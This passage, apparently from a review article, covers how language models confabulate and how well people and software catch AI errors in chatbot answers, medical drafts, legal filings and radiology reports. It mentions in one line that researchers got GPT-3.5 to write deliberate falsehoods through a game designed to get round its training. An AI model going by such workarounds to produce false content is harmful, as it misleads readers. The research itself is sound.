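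The distinction does predict which errors researchers can fix. Kim and colleagues tried 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The correction methods that estimate the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they dealt with and 4% of the confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside information corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. The gap also appeared with methods that don't reword the question, so it can't be only because errors that survive every rewording also survive correction methods based on rewording.

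### The same word for unstable errors

Two years before Kim and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues had given "confabulation" almost the opposite meaning (Yarin Gal co-authored both papers). They define a confabulation as a wrong answer that is arbitrary, meaning that it can change with something irrelevant, such as the random numbers used in sampling. They explicitly exclude consistent mistakes that a model has learned from its training data. De Boer and colleagues also exclude these, and call a model with such a mistake misinformed. Kim and colleagues would usually call the same mistake a confabulation.

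The two definitions overlap. Farquhar and colleagues asked the model LLaMA 2 Chat 70B about the function of STARD10, a protein that carries fats within cells. Its answers included controlling a growth pathway, organising the cell's internal skeleton and regulating the exchange of genes when egg and sperm cells form. Farquhar and colleagues count this as a confabulation because the answers vary. By Kim and colleagues' definition, it is also one if no other wording of the question leads to a right answer or an admission of doubt. A fourth answer was that the protein regulates the breakdown of fats. A lenient marker might accept that answer, and the whole case would then count as a semantic illusion.

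| Answers to one question, starting with a wrong one | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Some wrong, some right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time | A different kind of error | Confabulation |
| All wrong except for one "I don't know" | Depends on how much the answers vary | Expressed uncertainty |

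Both meanings are in current use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent with each other, as Farquhar and colleagues do. Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, in *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, apply the word more broadly, to any output that presents unsupported, fabricated or misleading information as fact. They found such output in 59% of 608 replies from a small Llama model, using prompts written to provoke it. Agreement between single annotators was only moderate, at 0.605 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A claim that "confabulations" are easy or hard to detect is therefore of little use unless the author specifies which kind.

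Farquhar's kind has the advantage that software can look for it without knowing the right answer. The program asks the same question about ten times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Then it calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

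SE = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. This simplest version treats every sampled answer as equally probable. If all ten answers about sotorasib are G12C, the entropy is zero. If six are G12C and four are G12D, it is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If all ten have different meanings, it is ln 10, or about 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the method gives the wrong one higher entropy 79% of the time on average. Shaw's judges faced the same kind of forced choice when they had to say which of two memories was false, so the formula Φ(d′/√2) applies, and semantic entropy's d′ is about 1.14. Shaw's judges reached 0.47 at best. At a d′ of 1.14, a program that wrongly flagged 10% of right answers would catch about 44% of wrong ones.

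The comparison with Shaw's judges is rough because the tasks differ, and the models in the experiment were early ones that answered short questions. Still, it suggests that a model's repeated answers contain much more information about whether it is wrong than people can get from a single human account. The figure covers all wrong answers, including those a model gives consistently, which the method cannot detect. Anyone who claims that models are indifferent to truth has to allow for the fact that their answers varied more when they were wrong.

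### When a model can say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues repeated their test with another instruction, which asked for the most likely answer but added, "If uncertain, say: I don't know." The share of errors that counted as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, while expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%. Most of the apparent confabulations were on questions that drew an admission of doubt in response to at least one prompt that invited it.

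People with confabulation seem less responsive to such an invitation. The patients with Alzheimer's disease who took the Confabulation Battery received a similar instruction, but confabulated on nearly half the questions on average. Nobody tested them without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat. Such instructions don't always work on models either. DeepSeek-V3 received one and still invented birthdays for Adam Kalai.

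A change in how a model operates can have a similar effect. *The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines 200 trivia answers from a very small reasoning model, which can write out intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. Reasoning therefore made the model more accurate overall, but it also raised the number of wrong answers per 100 questions from at most 28 to 83.

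The study sorts the confabulations into Kopelman's two clinical types, 29% spontaneous and 37% provoked. It identifies them by how probable the model's words were, how much the answer elaborated, and how far the model's reported confidence differed from its actual confidence. Its labels agreed fairly well with hand labels on 50 answers, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the clinical types don't quite fit. Kopelman's spontaneous confabulations come without prompting, and this model was always answering questions, so by that standard all its confabulations were provoked. The division is really between elaborate, confident errors and brief ones. The study covers only 200 answers from one model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the percentages are weak evidence about the large models that most people use.

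Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, another very small model, 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It got 235 right, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. It refused only questions about things later than its training data, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. It never refused obscure questions about earlier events, and it got about two-thirds of them wrong. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the winner. A reader who took the refusals as proof that this model recognised the limits of its knowledge would have trusted it too much on old and obscure facts.

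Kazei then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the end of the question. It predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer 7 percentage points better than predictions based on the question's wording alone. The margin was 16 points for a second model and too small to be reliable for a third. When he shifted Qwen's internal state away from refusal, most refusals became confabulations, while correct answers stayed correct. The shift seems to have affected whether the model attempted an answer without changing what it knew.

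He found no distinct internal feature for confabulation, and suggests that the ordinary process of answering produces one when a fact is missing. This loosely resembles accounts of patients in whom remembering continues without a working check. It also fits the claim by Hicks and colleagues that a false answer is not a malfunction of the usual process. The more practical finding for readers is that fluency was nearly useless as a signal of whether an answer was right. On average, Qwen gave each word fragment a probability of about 0.90 in right answers and 0.86 in wrong ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

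### What a reader learns by asking again

Doctors check for confabulation by comparing a patient's story with what he said on another day. A chatbot user can do the same in a few seconds by asking the question again, preferably in a new conversation.

Rewording a question catches unstable errors more easily than stable ones. Invented birthdays are an easy case. Semantic illusions are harder to catch because most rewordings still fail. If each rewording independently has a 13% to 17% chance of producing the right answer, three rewordings will produce it at least once in 34% to 43% of cases, and ten will in 75% to 84%. The reader may notice a problem sooner if the wrong answers also differ from each other.

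A disagreement between answers can show a reader that something is wrong, but not which answer to believe. Choosing the majority answer could make things worse, because in a typical semantic illusion only a small minority of answers are right. A reader may also miss the disagreement between G12C and G12D, which differ by one letter, unless he compares them closely. Some disagreements are harmless. In one of Farquhar's examples, the method raised a false alarm because some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998.

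Long answers are harder to compare. Two biographies of the same person can differ without contradicting each other, since one may cover the family and the other the career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had software split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask each question several times. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but few readers would do it by hand.

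None of this helps when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Such an answer may repeat a common misconception from the training data, in which case many readers will already believe it and a careless search may confirm it. Seven detection methods that rely on a model's uncertainty missed 50% of the confabulations that remained in Kim's test after the models were invited to say "I don't know", compared with 36% of the semantic illusions. Results varied widely between methods, but the higher miss rate for confabulations makes sense, because the models stated these errors without doubt under every condition.

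Asking a chatbot the same question again can even make its stable errors more convincing. Suppose it gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and stable, six are wrong and unstable, and four are wrong and stable. If a reader asks every question again and discards the answers that change, 94 remain, and 96% of them are right, up from 90%. The reader then has good reason to trust the remaining answers more, including the four that are wrong. If developers train models to admit doubt or withhold unstable answers, a larger share of the errors that reach readers will be stable.

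## Which AI errors people catch, by kind of error

Most readers see a chatbot's answer once and decide whether to believe it, although asking the same question twice would expose some errors. Several experiments have tested people under these conditions, using chatbot answers, automatic ratings or medical drafts with errors known to the researchers. The false-memory view predicts a d′ of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 regardless of the error or the reader, while the view based on knowledge and checking predicts that d′ will vary with both. If the cues that help people detect human invention don't work on model text, readers who rely on wording will do no better than chance.

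### Recognising a machine's writing

Many studies test whether readers can tell that a machine wrote a text, which is a different skill from noticing that the text is false. Someone using a chatbot already knows that a machine wrote every sentence, so recognising its style can't help them tell which sentences are false.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had people read short news texts and rate each on two sliders, one for whether a human or a machine had written it and one for whether it was fake or legitimate. Six models, including GPT-4o, had written most of the texts. Average authorship ratings were almost the same for human and machine texts, with a gap of 0.04 standard deviations (p = .38).

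Loth and colleagues' evidence does not firmly support their conclusion that people cannot tell machine writing from human writing. About 98% of the texts came from machines, so probably fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human writing, which leaves a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations either way. The reported counts also conflict. According to the paper, 1,054 participants each rated at least five texts, which would give at least 5,270 judgements rather than 2,318.

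Health professionals did somewhat better in an experiment by Kaur and colleagues, summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. The 49 participants correctly identified 73% of the replies to patients that GPT-3.5 had written but only 50% of those by real doctors, which gives a d′ of 0.61 for telling the two apart. Although participants had some ability to recognise the AI's replies, their ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets.

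### Small errors and large ones

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested error detection directly. They had GPT-3.5 write a true answer, a slightly false one and a grossly false one to each of 54 questions from a collection meant to draw common falsehoods from models. One true answer gave a colour as white. The slightly false version changed it to pale violet, and the grossly false version changed it to neon green and called it a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide". In January 2024, 419 people in the United States each rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

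Participants believed the true answers most, with an average rating of 3.99, followed by the slightly false ones at 3.21 and the grossly false ones at 2.43. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, they caught 29% of the slight errors and 53% of the gross ones.

Nahar and colleagues call this performance near or below chance because random ratings would be 1 or 2 in 40% of cases. The false-alarm rate is a better comparison, because a reader who leans towards believing answers can fall below 40% and still be able to tell true from false. Participants rated 72% of the true answers as accurate, and the other 28% include answers they were unsure about, so the false-alarm rate was at most 28%. Even at that maximum, d′ for gross errors would be 0.66, which is higher than Shaw's judges of false memories achieved. For slight errors it would be only 0.03, though it would rise to about 0.72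 if the actual false-alarm rate was 10%. Whatever the false-alarm rate, the difference in d′ between the two kinds of error is z(53%) − z(29%), or about 0.64 from unrounded figures, because both are compared with the same true answers.

About half of the participants saw the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" with every answer. They caught 32% of the slight errors, compared with 25% without the warning, and 57% of the gross errors, compared with 48%. They rated true answers 4.00 on average, almost the same as the 3.98 without the warning. If the false-alarm rate was also unchanged, the warning raised d′ by about 0.2 for both kinds of error. This is better than the result of most studies of the Bad News game, in which players became more suspicious of true and false headlines alike. However, the warning did not significantly reduce how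 often people liked or shared the false answers.

GPT-3.5, now an old model, wrote these errors on request rather than by mistake, in a game the researchers devised to get round its training against making things up. The tone also changed with the size of the error. A reader who distrusted talk of closely guarded secrets could have rejected the neon green answer without knowing the right colour, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of knowledge from that of wording.

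When asked why they had judged answers to be false, participants mostly gave reasons to do with content: 71% mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mainly in Germany and Switzerland, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Among those who said they had come across hallucinations, 58% had recognised them by poor content quality and 5% by intuition or common sense. Such answers describe only the errors people noticed, and one participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

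Experts can also overlook errors in an AI system's judgements. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied a system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities without help. Then they saw the system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could change their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the system's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the system could be wrong and that its scores should be verified, but not that any scores had been changed.

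Counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound scores. This gives d′ = z(44%) − z(10%) = −0.15 + 1.28, or about 1.13. The full range of agreement ratings gives a similar answer. A planted error received lower agreement than a sound score 77% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.04 by the forced-choice formula used for Shaw's judges. Larger errors were easier to catch:

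| Size of the planted error | Caught | d′, if the false-alarm rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 |

These values are well above the 0.19 to 0.47 for Shaw's judges, but the comparison is only rough. Shaw's judges had nothing to compare a memory with, whereas the experts had already watched and scored every video. When the system gave a 5 to a video an expert had given a 1, the expert only had to notice the difference. Dong and colleagues also excluded 8 of the 34 altered scores, either because the experts had not clearly agreed on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. They measured false alarms only on scores within one point of the reference. Both choices probably raised d′. But the experts' own unaided scores agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the "missed"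 errors may have been differences of opinion.

The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound score. Dong and colleagues treat this as a gap between recognising a bad score and acting on it, but an expert whose own score was right had no reason to change it when the system's was wrong. Only 17% of the revisions that followed a planted error moved towards it, so most of the errors that experts missed did little damage. That protection depends on forming a judgement first, because someone who starts from the AI's draft has no earlier score to keep.

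Both experiments found that people catch large errors more often than small ones, as the view based on knowledge and checking predicted. A small error fits most of what the reader knows, much as Moses fits the story of the Ark. The false-memory view does not explain why size matters, and its range for d′ is too low for the gross errors, though the slight errors in *Fakes of Varying Shades* may fall within it. Levine's truth-default theory can explain the effect of size, because Levine lists conflict with known facts among the things that make people doubt.

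### Missing facts and false additions

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that AI omissions are harder to review in legal work than other AI errors. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but nothing in a brief points to an important precedent the AI left out, and "the only way to find it is to redo the work". The view based on knowledge and checking also implies that omissions should be harder to catch, since no sentence contradicts what the reader knows. The other two views make no clear prediction because they concern how people judge statements.

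Language models that check other models' work are worse at catching missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave such checkers pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. The eight designs they compared scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Chance would give 50%.

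Studies of people have not yet found such a gap. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI drafts of replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

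At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average they missed the errors in about two thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent a given flawed draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. Neither summary reports how often doctors "corrected" something that was right, so d′ can't be calculated from them.

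Fox and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that doctors catch omissions about as often as factual errors. But it included only four errors, so it can't show much about whether doctors catch some kinds more often than others. The omissions were also unusually easy to catch, because the patient's message described the symptoms. A doctor who read it carefully could recognise the danger from medical knowledge, without searching a long record for what the draft had left out.

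Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, ran a harder test, using errors a model had made by itself. Llama 3.3 summarised hospital records and conversations between doctors and patients. Three clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted important sentences the summary had left out, and corrected the summary. In the 38 reviews they did without the researchers' error-flagging software, they found 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences.

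Both figures probably overstate how well the clinicians caught errors. One of the three said they rewrote most summaries from scratch, which removes false sentences whether or not the writer has noticed them. When looking for omissions, the clinicians highlighted 33 sentences per review, and only about 15% of these were omissions according to the answer key. The sources seem to have averaged 80 to 90 sentences, so someone who highlighted 33 at random would have found nearly 40% of the omissions. Another model, GPT-5, produced the answer key using one human-written summary as its guide to what was important, and clinicians could reasonably disagree with the key. All three clinicians were co-authors of the study.

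What counts as an omission is partly a matter of opinion. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 draft discharge notes that found six omissions. Six doctors had also written notes for the same patients without AI, and in 21 of 36 cases they left out the same item as the draft, so the missing facts may not have been important enough to include. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. That is plausible, but in the studies with catch rates for both kinds of error, the difference is too small or too poorly measured to confirm it.

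### Errors that are easy to check

Invented court cases get into court filings even though they should be among the easiest AI errors to catch, since a search in a legal database shows whether a case exists. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings that contained invented citations, and the number has grown every year despite sanctions from judges. Experienced lawyers miss these errors too. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a senior King's Counsel in Australia who apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria for citing non-existent judgments in a murder case. It also describes a brief in the American *Lindell* case with nearly thirty defective citations, including invented cases, misquotations and misstated rulings.

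Court cases over AI-invented citations can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody knows how many such citations lawyers removed before filing or how many remain in filings that no one has checked. A thousand flawed filings could be half of 2,000 flawed drafts, or 1% of 100,000. The cases do show that an error can reach a court even when a single search would have exposed it.

Each of the three views can explain part of this. A lawyer may accept the AI's statements by default, and even an experienced one doesn't know every judgment, so an invented case goes unnoticed if nobody looks it up. A citation may also make a statement look better supported. Ryser and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant, and trusted the answers less once they had checked the references. So readers were still relying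 on a cue that had lost its value, as the view about cues predicts.

Errors about real cases take longer to check. In interviews with American public defenders for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), one lawyer said that AI tools from the legal publishers often cite cases that don't support the principle in question. The lawyer discovered this only by reading the cases. Others said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. Liu and colleagues tested five AI models as checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors, and all five also struggled with the subtler kinds. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0%, which reflects both errors found and false alarms, implies that only about two in five of its flags were right.

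Doctors do correct many details that they can check against what they know of the patient. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that they often change names, drug doses and details of tests in AI-drafted notes. As with the court filings, a record of corrections omits the errors that nobody corrected. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, users of AI drafts said they verified about 70% of the content on average. They checked less thoroughly if they trusted the tools more, and more thoroughly if they had seen errors. Some may have sensibly focused on the passages most likely to be wrong, which the survey can't distinguish from carelessness.

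Programmers have an advantage over both groups because they can run the code to see whether it works. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) followed 917 students through 2,636 sessions of work with AI-written code. The researchers had put bugs in some of the code, mostly small changes such as a different operator or number. Students succeeded in 89.57% of sessions, but that figure measures finished work, not the share of bugs they noticed. A small bug that a reader would overlook can still make a program fail, which alerts the student that something is wrong, while a false sentence in a medical summary gives no such signal.

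### What the checker knows

In radiology, who checks a report for errors seems to matter somewhat, whereas it hardly matters who judges other people's memories. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports that contained planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%. The review doesn't give false-alarm rates, so the senior group may have been more willing to mark things as wrong as well as better at finding errors.

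Radiologists can be accurate without raising many false alarms, however. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in radiology reports, with two readers for each report. They marked only three errors in 32 readings of reports without planted errors. They marked an average of 1.3 errors per reading in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. These totals don't show whether the errors they marked were the planted ones, but the close match suggests that many were.

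The primary-care doctors in Biro's experiment were also experts, but they caught only about a third of the errors. One likely reason is that they were trying to answer patients, while the radiologists were looking for errors. This difference also mattered with the Moses illusion. The kinds of error differed too, since some in the radiology reports were spelling mistakes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that radiologists are better checkers than primary-care doctors.

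Experience may also have made a difference in the emergency department. Besides the six omissions, the audit found one confabulation, a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. With only one error and one doctor who missed it, this could easily be chance. The three clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study found 70%, 63% and 20% of omissions without help. This range suggests that people differ in how many omissions they catch, but the clinicians also read different documents.

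Experts can miss errors outside their own subject. In the *EduPanel* study, a video about the cell division that produces eggs and sperm placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of division, although cells copy their DNA before division begins. The AI system caught the error, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The experts knew about teaching, but judging this explanation took knowledge of cell biology, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

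Familiarity with misinformation may itself help a little. In Loth and colleagues' study, people who said they were more familiar with fake news were better at judging whether texts were fake (r = .29). But they rated their own familiarity, and people who keep up with fake news may just know more about current events.

These results favour the view based on knowledge and checking over the false-memory view, but the evidence is thinner than it is for the size of errors. A better experiment would give doctors and lawyers the same set of medical and legal errors, as Cantor and Marsh did with biologists and historians, and count false alarms as well as catches.

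### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of the catch rates are for errors that researchers planted, because they know where those errors are. The table also includes the few results for errors that models made on their own.

| Who checked what | Origin of the errors | Caught | True items wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General readers, chatbot answers (Nahar and colleagues) | Written on request | 29% of slight errors, 53% of gross ones | At most 28% |
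| Teaching experts, AI scores (Dong and colleagues) | Planted | 44% | 10% |
| Primary-care doctors, draft replies (Biro and colleagues) | Planted | About 33% | Not reported |
| Radiologists, reports (Gertz and colleagues) | Planted | 80% to 89% | Not reported |
| Three clinicians, AI summaries (Bedi and colleagues) | Natural | 50% of omissions, 47% of unsupported sentences | High for omissions, by the study's own key |
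| Six emergency doctors, a draft discharge note | Natural | 5 of 6 removed the one invented procedure | Not reported |

Natural errors do not look consistently easier or harder to catch than planted ones, but the studies in the table differ in too many other ways to support a firm conclusion.

Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. Every error planted in *RadMatch* was meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they marked to be insignificant. Omissions are even harder to imitate. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. An experiment that uses only complete omissions therefore leaves out many of the cases a doctor would meet, in which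 part of the information survives under another heading.

A natural error may also be more plausible than a planted one. A model's own mistakes tend to be probable statements, while someone who plants an error usually replaces a probable statement with a less probable one. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial note-taking products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. A reader who didn't know the consultation was by telephone would find nothing odd in such a note.

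Errors are often more common in experiments than in ordinary use. Two thirds of the answers in *Fakes of Varying Shades* were false, and 4 of the 18 drafts in Biro's experiment contained errors. Bottoms and colleagues' results with distorted questions suggest that a doctor who meets one bad draft in a hundred may catch a smaller share of bad drafts than Biro's doctors did. The error rate in ordinary use depends on the tool and on what counts as an error. Among the studies that Bedi and colleagues cite, one test of medical notes found hallucination rates of 1% to 2%, while another study found at least one hallucination in 42% of summaries.

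With natural errors, the main difficulty is knowing what the checker should have found. Researchers often use notes written by clinicians as the answer key. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. When an error is missing from the key, researchers count it as a false alarm if the checker notices it and leave it out of the catch rate if the checker misses it, which makes the rate too high.

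Comparing what two independent checkers find gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second checker has found half of the first one's errors. If that checker finds half of all errors, there are about 30 in total. The two have found 25 between them, so about five remain. This method assumes that one checker's misses are unrelated to the other's. The studies of error size suggest otherwise, because nearly everyone finds small errors harder to see. Two checkers will therefore tend to miss the same errors, and more than five probably remain.

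## How confidence, warnings and search results change what people catch

A chatbot may state a false answer flatly or hedge, explain it in a line or a long paragraph, and show it with or without search results. Experimenters can keep the answer fixed and change only the presentation. As with the Bad News game, such a change can raise the catch rate without raising d′.

People rely heavily on apparent confidence when they judge each other's memories, as Schooler's judges did with road-sign descriptions. If people judge chatbots the same way, a model's tone will influence which of its errors they catch.

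### How much of a model's doubt reaches the reader

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. For multiple-choice questions, a model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For short trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Chatbot users normally see neither number. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that each answer was right.

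The models' confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, and the readers' confidence was higher for the right one 59% or 60% of the time. The forced-choice formula used for Shaw's judges gives a d′ of 0.94 to 1.10 for the models and 0.32 to 0.37 for the readers. The models' confidence therefore contained information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

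The readers' d′ is within the range of 0.2 to 0.5 that the false-memory view predicts. But the view based on knowledge and checking also predicts a low value here, because few of the readers knew the subjects and those with trivia questions were told not to look anything up. People who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were no better at spotting wrong answers. That fits the false-memory view slightly better, although these people may not have known more than the others.

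In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and stated certainty of explanations shown to 179 people. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right from wrong. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Longer answers may even deserve less trust, since the older models in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* tended to write more when they were less certain.

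Stated certainty also had a strong effect on trust, which was highest for answers that began "I am sure", lower for "I am somewhat sure" and lowest for "I am not sure". To test whether such wording could help readers, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which it happened to match the model's real confidence. In that subset, readers separated right from wrong answers better than readers of the ordinary explanations had. This was only a simulation, because nobody used a chatbot that hedged this way throughout, but it suggests that hedging can become a valid cue again if it follows the model's actual uncertainty.

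Better judgement of the model's answers did not lead to better decisions, since people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Wrong advice can also remove doubts people would otherwise have had. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports three studies in which an AI gave wrong suggestions and people could answer "I don't know". When no money was at stake, people with the AI were correct about a third as often as people without it, and felt more confident. Some of them must have missed questions they could have got right on their own.

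### Hedges that track errors and hedges that don't

Models' hedges are usually uninformative, though accounts differ on how common they are. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models used few hedges and put their confidence at 94% on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that hedges are common in model text but do not reliably reflect the model's certainty.

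*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested the effects of well-placed and badly placed hedges. In the puzzle it used, a person who can see the target pattern tells an AI which piece to place, for example "the pink spiral piece at the top left". The AI sees 24 similar pieces and picks one. 210 people read records of such exchanges with GPT-4.1 and said whether they would accept each move, undo it, or ask for more information. Only 36% of the moves were right.

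The researchers gave different groups different information about the same moves. The table counts any response other than acceptance as a rejection, and the d′ values are calculated from the average rates.

| What people saw | Wrong moves rejected | Right moves rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 22% | 21% | 0.02 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 43% | 21% | 0.61 |
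| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 64% | 26% | 0.98 |
| The same, with hedges wherever the model was uncertain | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 70% | 35% | 0.90 |

People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The AI often just repeated its instruction, which gave them nothing to compare. A precise description of the piece, with no hedging, raised d′ to 0.61 because people could check it against what they had asked for.

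The best-placed hedges raised d′ further, but no real system could produce them, since the researchers placed them using their knowledge of which moves were wrong. Readers didn't take full advantage of them. Someone who rejected every hedged move and judged the rest as well as people did from descriptions alone would have caught about 71% of the errors, with 21% false alarms. The actual readers caught 64%, with 26% false alarms. They accepted some hedged moves and became slightly more suspicious of correct moves without a hedge.

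Readers did worse with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty than with no hedges. On these moves, the model was no more uncertain when it was wrong than when it was right, so the hedges were close to random. They raised the catch rate by 7 points and the false-alarm rate by 19. Readers seem to have relied more on the unhelpful hedges and less on the useful comparison with their instruction. Newer models may estimate their own uncertainty better, but a developer who adds hedges without testing them could make errors harder to find.

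Showing uncertainty with numbers or colours can have the same problem as expressing it in words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on half of them. Everyone could click on links or search the web. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words the model had given a low probability.

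None of the confidence displays made people more accurate. Without a display, people rejected 53% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones, a d′ (a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones) of 0.99. With the shaded words, they trusted the answers more, rejecting 42% of the wrong ones and 12% of the right ones, but d′ was almost the same, at 0.97. With a single score, d′ was 0.57, although the differences in accuracy between groups were too small to be reliable. Shading may mislead because a model can give a word a low probability just because a synonym would have worked as well.

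Scores for each step had a different drawback. People who saw them searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no scores, and also clicked on fewer links. Their d′ was 0.89, so they were little worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones in this study. But if people use the scores instead of checking, they depend on the model's estimates being accurate, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

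### When readers think a person wrote it

Readers also respond to who they think wrote a text. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One commenter argued, for instance, that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should keep to the tradition. Different groups read the same comments with different labels and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5.

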